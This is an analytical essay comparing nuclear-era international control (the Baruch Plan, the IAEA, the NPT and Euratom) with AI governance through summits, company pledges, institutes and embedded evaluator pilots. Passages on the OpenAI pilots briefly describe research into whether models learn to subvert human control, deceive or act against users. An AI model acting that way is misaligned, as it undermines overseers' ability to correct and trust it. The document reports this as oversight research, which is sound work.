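The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* told the new commission to work "with the utmost despatch" and to make specific proposals on four subjects: exchanging basic scientific information, keeping atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments, and protecting, by inspection and other means, states that kept the rules against those that broke them. The proposals went to the Security Council, which could also give the commission directions on security matters. The commission's members were the eleven states on the council, plus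 Canada when it was not on the council.

The commission decided by majority vote, so no single country could block it, but it could adopt only recommendations. Any real control would need a treaty, and no treaty would be worth much without both the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Why inspection was not enough

The first detailed plan for international control came from Washington. In early 1946, a board of five consultants under a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson studied how such control could operate. Lilienthal, who would soon head the US Commission, led the board, and Oppenheimer was a member. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began with the obvious idea of outlawing atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check. They concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security.

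In the chapter that Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants start from the fact that nuclear power and bombs require much of the same work. An inspector in a nationally owned plant would therefore have to work out what the owners intended to do with the product. One estimate was that a single uranium-enriching diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such dreary work, and they expected local people to resent foreigners who pried into industrial secrets. They also thought that an agency which only inspected would fall behind the technology and be unable to search intelligently for devices based on principles its staff didn't know. Each country's suspicion that its rivals were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

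The consultants proposed international ownership instead. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and large reactors. Countries could operate safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence and with leased material. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its owner's motives. The Authority's researchers would do much of the inspecting in the course of their work.

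This applied the principle of the US Act to the whole world. The consultants admitted that they had left hard questions open, such as how to compensate the owners of uranium and how to distribute the plants so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its territory. They thought these problems manageable.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the UN commission, presented a tougher version at its first meeting on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept international ownership or management of everything dangerous and licensing for the rest. It added penalties, which the treaty would fix in advance, for possessing a bomb or bomb material illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence.

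Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto a punishment. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each block action by the Security Council. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need twelve months or less, which would leave little time for debate. The Carnegie Endowment notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

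Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, submitted a rival treaty. He restated its terms in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months they would pass national laws with severe penalties for violations. The draft was binding and reasonably precise, but it delegated almost no authority to anyone other than the states themselves. In July, according to a news report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

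The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about who would have to make concessions first. The Soviet draft required the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, to destroy them before there was any way to inspect other countries. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until a control system was working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to surveys and gave up the chance to build a bomb of its own. Gromyko described the proposed Authority as a kind of international trust that American monopolies would run as they saw fit. This was propaganda, but the Soviet Union had reason to fear a powerful body in which it had no veto, because it was usually outvoted in the UN and expected to be outvoted there too.

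A softer American plan might also have failed. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as attentive to the negotiations but not necessarily convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

### Ten votes to none

The scientists on the commission found it easier to agree. In September 1946 their committee reported unanimously that the available facts gave no reason to think effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet member added the reservation that these facts were limited. The scientists deliberately did not address whether control was politically possible.

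The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) then set out what an international agency would need at each stage of production. At mines and mills, inspectors with unrestricted access and their own means of weighing and testing would be enough. At refineries, they would also need the right to shut the plant for stocktaking. The agency would have to manage enrichment and plutonium extraction plants itself, because nobody could measure the material entering and leaving them accurately enough to rely on the figures. The commission thought that better measurements would not remove this need. It also considered the secret assembly of bombs almost impossible to detect, so the agency would have to prevent anyone from accumulating the fuel.

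The commission dropped compulsory international ownership of mines but kept most of what Baruch wanted. Inspectors would have unimpeded access to every participating country, and no country could use a veto to obstruct an inspection or protect a deliberate violator from punishment.

On 30 December 1946 ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), Gromyko said that the report failed to place the control system within the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should come first. The New York Herald Tribune's reporter, in a story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called the result "a historic agreement on major principles". But the recommendations were not binding,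 even on the ten countries that had voted for them.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union moved some way towards the majority by offering periodic international inspection of declared plants, which would remain nationally owned. The majority rejected the offer in April 1948 as technically inadequate. A month later, the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) declared an impasse and said the commission could not draft a treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November, again without creating any authority to carry it out.

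The United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) records that by 29 July 1949 the commission had concluded that more discussion would only harden the differences. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later. The General Assembly agreed to dissolve the commission on 11 January 1952, according to the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 30 January 1952* (1952), and replaced it with a Disarmament Commission. The draft in the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* gave the new commission the same membership as the old one.

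The commission produced careful technical work on where nuclear material could go missing and what an inspector would need to see. This was useful, and advisory bodies can do such work well, but it didn't restrain either side's bomb programme.

### Other bodies of 1945 and 1946

Several governments also founded nuclear bodies of their own in the first seventeen months after Hiroshima:

- The Soviet Union set up a Special Committee in August 1945 to direct its bomb project.
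- France created its Commissariat à l'énergie atomique in October 1945 to develop atomic energy for science, industry and defence.
- Britain opened a research establishment at Harwell at the start of 1946. An Atomic Energy Act that November let the minister of supply demand information, enter premises and require licences.
- Canada created an Atomic Energy Control Board in October 1946 with power to make regulations and issue licences.

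With the US and UN commissions, that makes six bodies by the end of 1946, not counting advisory committees. Anyone who counts AI institutes and panels as governance should count these too, including the ones whose main job was to build things. Oddly, counting bodies in the British case adds one for Harwell, a laboratory, but nothing for the minister's new legal powers, because the minister's department already existed.

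### The Agency's first powers

International inspection began with Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 for an agency that would spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Negotiators turned this into the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute came into force on 29 July 1957. A country that received nuclear material or equipment through the Agency had to promise not to use it for any military purpose, and to let the Agency check.

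Within those limits, the Agency's powers were strong. Inspectors had access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material, and to anyone who worked with it (English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). The Agency could also examine the designs of facilities, require records and reports, and approve the methods for reprocessing used fuel. If a country broke its promise, the Agency's Board of Governors could cut off assistance, demand the return of material, suspend the country's membership privileges and report it to the UN Security Council, but it could not fine anyone or close a plant.

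The main weakness of these powers was that they applied in few places. The rules covered only projects that the Agency assisted and others that governments chose to submit, so joining the Agency did not open a country's nuclear programme to inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union could belong to the Agency and go on making bombs, and a country with its own uranium and engineers did not need to ask for help. Most buyers of reactors dealt directly with the supplying country. In 1959 Japan became the first country to obtain uranium through the Agency, but it received only three tonnes, for a research reactor.

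The Agency did not adopt its first general safeguards rules until 1961, and those covered only reactors with a thermal output of less than 100 megawatts. It extended them to larger reactors in 1964, replaced them with a broader system in 1965, and later added reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants to that system. The system still applied only to particular plants and supplies, so a government could accept inspectors at one reactor and exclude them from another. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had agreed to supply before the Agency existed, and although India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, international inspectors had no right to check.

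### Euratom

Some European governments accepted much stronger controls in the same year. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in March 1957, and it came into force on 1 January 1958.

Euratom's powers applied directly to companies as well as to governments. Operators had to declare the technical characteristics of their plants and keep records of the nuclear material in them. Inspectors could go wherever the material was and question the people who handled it. If an operator resisted, Euratom's Commission could ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order to let inspectors in, and in urgent cases could issue the order itself. The penalties ran from a warning, through the loss of financial or technical help, to putting a company under outside administration for up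 to four months or taking away its nuclear material. Euratom also legally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, although companies kept the right to use it.

The Commission used these powers in 1990, when it put a German fuel manufacturer in Lingen under temporary administration because the company had not kept proper track of enriched uranium. The court upheld the decision.

Euratom, however, had a different purpose from the Agency. Its inspectors checked that operators used material as they had declared, and the treaty exempted material for defence. France could therefore belong to Euratom and build a bomb, which it tested in 1960. Euratom is good evidence that states will give an international body real power over their companies when they trust each other and want to build an industry together, but it is weaker evidence of what rivals would accept.

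### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and came into force on 5 March 1970. All other states that joined gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and had to accept Agency inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether imported or produced domestically. This was a much larger obligation than that of 1957. The five states with nuclear weapons had no such duty, though they later volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection. Countries that stayed outside the treaty, such as India, were not bound by it.

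The Agency's board approved a model for the new comprehensive safeguards agreements in 1971. A state had to keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, report its stocks and any changes in them, and hand over design information about its plants. Inspectors could compare the accounts with the plant's records, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. The aim was to detect the diversion of enough material for a bomb in time for other countries to respond.

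On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared facilities. If the Agency thought its information was inadequate, it could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but the state had to agree to give access. The board could call the inspection essential and urgent and, if the state still refused, report the state to the Security Council. A state could also object to individual inspectors.

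The system resembled the Soviet offer of 1947 more than the Baruch Plan, since countries kept control of their plants and inspectors visited the declared ones. It relied heavily on measuring nuclear material, which the UN commission had thought insufficient for the most dangerous plants. The commission had advised that the agency should manage those plants even if measurement improved, as it had by 1970.

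| Question | UN commission, 1946 | The Agency, 1957 | The Agency after 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the body compel information? | No; it relied on what governments offered | Yes, about assisted or submitted projects | Yes, about all peaceful nuclear material in treaty states without the bomb |
| 2. Can it inspect or test? | No | Yes, at those projects | Yes, at declared sites; elsewhere the state had to agree |
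| 3. Can it make rules or license? | No; recommendations only | Rules for those projects; no general licensing | Safeguards rules; still no licensing of national programmes |
| 4. Can it stop an activity? | No | It could withhold or recall its own assistance | Much the same; it could not close a national plant |
| 5. Can it punish? | No | Loss of assistance and membership privileges; a report to the Security Council | Much the same |
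| 6. Has it used any of these powers? | It had none to use | Not in its first year | Yes; regular inspections, and reports on Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993 |

Between 1957 and 1970, the Agency's powers grew mostly because it could inspect more countries and plants. What it could do to a country that broke the rules hardly changed. A score that gave one point for each kind of power would miss most of this growth.

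This part of the nuclear record supports the claim that weaker arrangements prepare the way for stronger ones. When the treaty's negotiators needed an inspectorate, the Agency already had staff, working rules and some years of experience. But unlike the UN commission, the Agency started in 1957 with binding powers over a small area, which the treaty then enlarged.

Inspections could also begin long after a state joined the treaty. States had 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring their safeguards agreements into force, but North Korea, which joined in 1985, did not have one in force until 1992.

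### Undeclared sites

Iraq was a party to the treaty and had accepted comprehensive safeguards, and Agency inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council imposed much wider inspection powers as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors used these powers to discover a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings they previously had no routine right to enter.

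The next test was North Korea, where the Agency's analysis of samples in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The Agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Agency's board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy within months of their first visit, but the Agency had no way to make the government let them into the two sites, and the Security Council did not force it to.

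These failures led to the model Additional Protocol, which the Agency's board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can take environmental samples, since tiny traces may reveal undeclared work. They can generally demand access with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting.

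The protocol still does not let inspectors search wherever they like. At a location the state has not declared, they can ask to take samples to resolve a specific question, and the state may restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive information. The UN commission's 1946 recommendation was considerably stronger, with unimpeded access and certain punishment for violations. Like the reform of the credit rating agencies, the protocol came after the weaker system had failed.

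The protocol is also optional, although around 140 states have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003 and never ratified it, but applied it voluntarily until 2006. Iran resumed applying it in 2016 under an agreement with the major powers that limited its nuclear programme, and stopped again in 2021.

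## AI summits, declarations and company pledges

AI governance scores best on a count of international bodies. Governments have held four global summits on AI since November 2023, and Switzerland is due to host a fifth in 2027. They have also set up a network of testing institutes, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue at the United Nations, and a new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. More than twenty companies have made public promises about safety. In the first three years after Hiroshima, the only international nuclear body was a UN commission that ended in deadlock.

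### From the White House to New Delhi

The company pledges came first, in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having people inside and outside the company search its models for dangerous flaws before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publishing what the models can and cannot do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

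The summits began that November at Bletchley Park in England.

| Summit | Main texts | Who backed them | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | To cooperate in identifying the risks of frontier AI, support a research network and keep talking |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | To work with companies on safeguards against severe risks |
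| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety framework before the next summit, and not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States or Britain | To pursue shared priorities such as wider access, trustworthy systems and sustainability |
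| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 to 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | To follow voluntary principles under seven headings, from access to AI resources to secure systems |

The Seoul summit shows how much a total depends on what counts as a separate text. Besides the two texts in the table, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a Seoul Declaration, with a statement of intent on safety science attached. Companies also issued a second text, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024).

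In one document from the Seoul summit, technology companies "affirm the importance of the values of Safety, Innovation, and Inclusivity". Someone counting could record Seoul as one summit or as five documents. China took part in person (UK government, 2024) but did not sign the ministers' statement.

Sources differ on how many endorsers the New Delhi declaration has. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations and called the declaration nonbinding. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, gave the number as 88 countries in the headline, and Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, later listed 91 endorsers.

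By any of these figures, the number of backers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the commitments did not get stronger. Ministers at Seoul hoped to have proposals on shared risk thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris statement set no thresholds. Britain declined to sign it, complaining that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. A hundred governments can more easily accept general principles than a limit on what their companies may build, so a long list of signatures may mean that the text commits them to little.

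### Two texts on three scales

The scales of obligation, precision and delegation can measure more exactly how little summit declarations bind governments. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the wording about what they would do is much milder.

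The declaration's firmest verb is "resolve", which the countries use four times, always to promise further cooperation. They resolve to work together, to intensify and sustain their cooperation, to support a network of scientific research and to sustain a global dialogue. Elsewhere they "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "note". They say that frontier AI companies have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The declaration therefore imposes little obligation.

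Precision is low too. The declaration contains no threshold, no required test and no date, apart from the hope of meeting again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total, including once in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Delegation is absent, since no court, agency or secretariat is responsible for interpreting the text or checking compliance. This puts the declaration in the lowest of the eight types ranked by Abbott and colleagues, alongside the G7.

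The companies' commitments at Seoul were more definite than anything governments had promised at Bletchley. In AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, and most of the commitments that follow use "will". They will assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how they intend to stay below them. If they cannot stay below the thresholds, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

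Obligation is still low, because these undertakings are "voluntary commitments" and companies can change their approach if they publish their reasons. Precision is harder to score, but medium seems fair. The text contains one real deadline, for publishing a framework by the Paris summit, a definition of frontier AI, and a statement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and Tech Monitor noted at the time that there was no common definition of them. A company could therefore keep its word by setting a threshold so high that none of its models would ever reach it.

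The pledges delegate almost no authority to outsiders. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

Abbott and colleagues allow only high or low scores, so the Seoul commitments belong either in the bottom type or, if one scores their precision as high, one place above it with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union signed Helsinki's human rights provisions without being legally bound by them, and dissidents then spent years citing that signature against it. A public promise gives outsiders a standard to appeal to, which is a large part of the case for pledges.

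Pledges can also be agreed quickly and across borders. The UK government announced the Seoul commitments less than seven months after the Bletchley summit, and companies from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, France and Canada signed them. No legislature has authority over all of those companies, and a treaty binding them would have taken far longer to negotiate, if governments had managed it at all.

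### The institute network

In 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, giving institutional form to the research cooperation promised at Bletchley. The network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a refocusing on long-term priorities and said that Britain would coordinate the network.

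In a plain count, the network is one body both before and after its change of name. The new name describes the work fairly well. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The guidance covers how to decide what a test is for, choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities and record the results so that others can compare them. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

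Agreed testing methods are useful because two evaluators who test the same model differently can easily reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous. A future regulator would need such methods too. But the network cannot require a company to hand over a model for testing, and China, which has several of the leading developers, is not a member.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations has a wider membership but a narrower mandate. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (August 2025) created a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its two chairs. Neither the panel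 nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

In 1946 the General Assembly asked much more of its atomic energy commission than it has of the AI panel. The commission failed, so a modest mandate may be sensible this time. But the AI panel cannot prescribe anything, so it is a step further from control than the commission, which could at least draft a system of inspection.

Even the modest version met some opposition. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, cast one of the two votes against. The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, warning that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's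 *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

The first dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compared the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law, while the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Delegations also said little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. The most promising common ground was access to the technology, especially for countries that lack it.

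The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its chairs will then try to reach "common understandings" on governance priorities. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies in its 2027–28 session.

The newest organisation has a firmer legal footing. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. A permanent organisation founded by a signed agreement could gain powers over time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did, but that agency had some inspection rights from the start. The Shanghai organisation's declared aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

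### Whether companies kept their word

Voluntary promises can still change what companies do, and there is some evidence of how far these did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

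This method would give a score of zero to a company that had excellent security but disclosed nothing about it, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. The low scores are therefore better evidence that the public cannot tell whether companies kept the promise than that companies broke it. Because no inspector checks the commitment, that uncertainty is nearly as serious a problem as a broken promise.

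The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because a company either has published a framework or hasn't. Six companies had published safety policies for the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. After Seoul, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed twelve companies with frameworks, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. The frameworks commonly cover the capabilities that would call for new precautions, security for model weights, and conditions for halting a release. Several companies published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline had an effect.

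Twelve is also only 60% of the 20 companies that had signed by February 2025. Nobody could penalise the other eight.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so much of the improvement needs no new ideas. Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies promised at Seoul, so a low score indicates a weak framework but does not prove that a company broke its promise.

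The record on access before release is more uneven. Four major developers agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report of April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided that access to the British institute. The finding comes from a journalist rather than an audit, and describes the situation less than six months after the promise.

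The best-known dispute over whether a company broke a pledge concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later and added detail afterwards. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google, which had earlier described the March release as experimental, replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the British institute and other outside testers. But it told Time that it had given the institute the model only after the public release.

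The critics have the stronger argument about the spirit of the commitments, since a safety report is most useful before the public can use the model, but Google has a case on the wording. The companies promised at Seoul to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on their models, but they set no date for the report and agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". A precise rule might have settled the argument quickly, and a body with delegated authority could have ruled on it. Without either, the parliamentarians could only embarrass Google, and even that depended on Google having signed the commitments.

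### Access by contract

In autumn 2026 two companies went further and pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. In the White House accord signed that month, companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

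Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out the terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

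| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What access do they have? | Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Each assessor works within an agreed scope |
| Who may publish? | METR; Anthropic cannot veto a report | The assessors; OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who may redact? | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI, for confidential information |
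| May evaluators object in public? | Yes; METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Who may end the arrangement? | Anthropic can withdraw its consent; no law gives METR a right to stay | The pilots run for a fixed time, and OpenAI decides whether to extend them |

These are better terms than most outside testers have had. An evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot tell what happened in training, and a company that can veto a report can suppress an unfavorable one. METR's right to comment on redactions also discourages Anthropic from abusing them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

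Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected that comparison a month before the terms appeared. Gyges argued that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The published terms answer part of this criticism, because METR can report what it finds without permission, but they do not answer the point about revocation. If Anthropic locked out METR, it would mainly risk its reputation, while a bank that locked out its examiners would be defying a regulator with legal powers to punish it.

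OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six. The team is to examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning.

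NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the choice of assessors. He also pointed out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, which is a fair defence of the company but also the weakness of the arrangement.

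On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models might act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo was free to say this publicly but could not make OpenAI widen the access.

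## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body whose specialists can find dangerous abilities in frontier models. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). But its legal position is much like Apollo's at OpenAI, because it can examine only what a company agrees to show it. In September 2026 it lost early access to some of the most important new models after the US government asked their developers to hold them back.

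### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Counting announcements would give three bodies by then, although it was the same project throughout. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

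The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains why ministers wanted a testing body of their own. Companies did safety research, but to no common standard. Some tests concern national security and require very sensitive knowledge, so only a government can run them. Ministers also argued that governments could not regulate AI effectively until they understood it better. This is the usual argument for starting with a voluntary body, which lets a government acquire expertise before it decides on the law.

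By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By May it had more than 30 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and had released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. It also published its first test results, for models already available to the public. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of the models' safeguards, and how well the models could act on their own.

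The institute now has much more money. In a speech on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, put its funding at £80 million a year and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year, over 25,000 times as much (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes what Britain has gained from the institute. Its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities while testing frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use Inspect. The institute has brought good technical people into government, although companies pay more. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help.

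Britain has built much of the administrative capacity a regulator would need, but Parliament has not yet given the institute any rules to enforce.

### The first wave of institutes

When Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something like one. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave", because the process that led to Bletchley had heavily influenced all three and they had the same basic design. Each was a technical government body with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

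The three institutes did research, worked on standards and encouraged cooperation between governments and companies. Model testing was central to all this work. Standards come closest to rule-making, but the American and Japanese institutes were only developing standard procedures, which nobody had to follow.

Britain's institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The budget of Japan's institute was unclear.

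The study also shows that counting each institute as one hides large differences among the seven. The European Union's AI Office tests models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes, but it also regulates the AI market across the EU. Canada's institute had a budget but had not yet published any news of its work. Singapore had given the role to an existing research centre.

Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts thought the first wave of institutes specialised too narrowly, others thought they duplicated the work of standards bodies, and others worried that their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. This last worry arises partly because the institutes lack legal powers and so depend on companies' goodwill for access.

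### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation in London, published *Safety first?* on 17 May 2024. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on testing AI models, and concluded that the British approach was not providing proper assurance of safety. At the time, three of the four developers that had promised Britain early access had reportedly not yet given it.

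Part of their criticism was that the institute's testers had limited access to the models. The testers usually sent prompts through the kind of interface that software developers use. They could not examine the training data, which made it harder to judge whether a model might have dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for. They also could not be sure that the public would get the model they had tested. A company could pass the test with one version and sell another, and even small changes to a product can alter its behaviour or undo its safety features.

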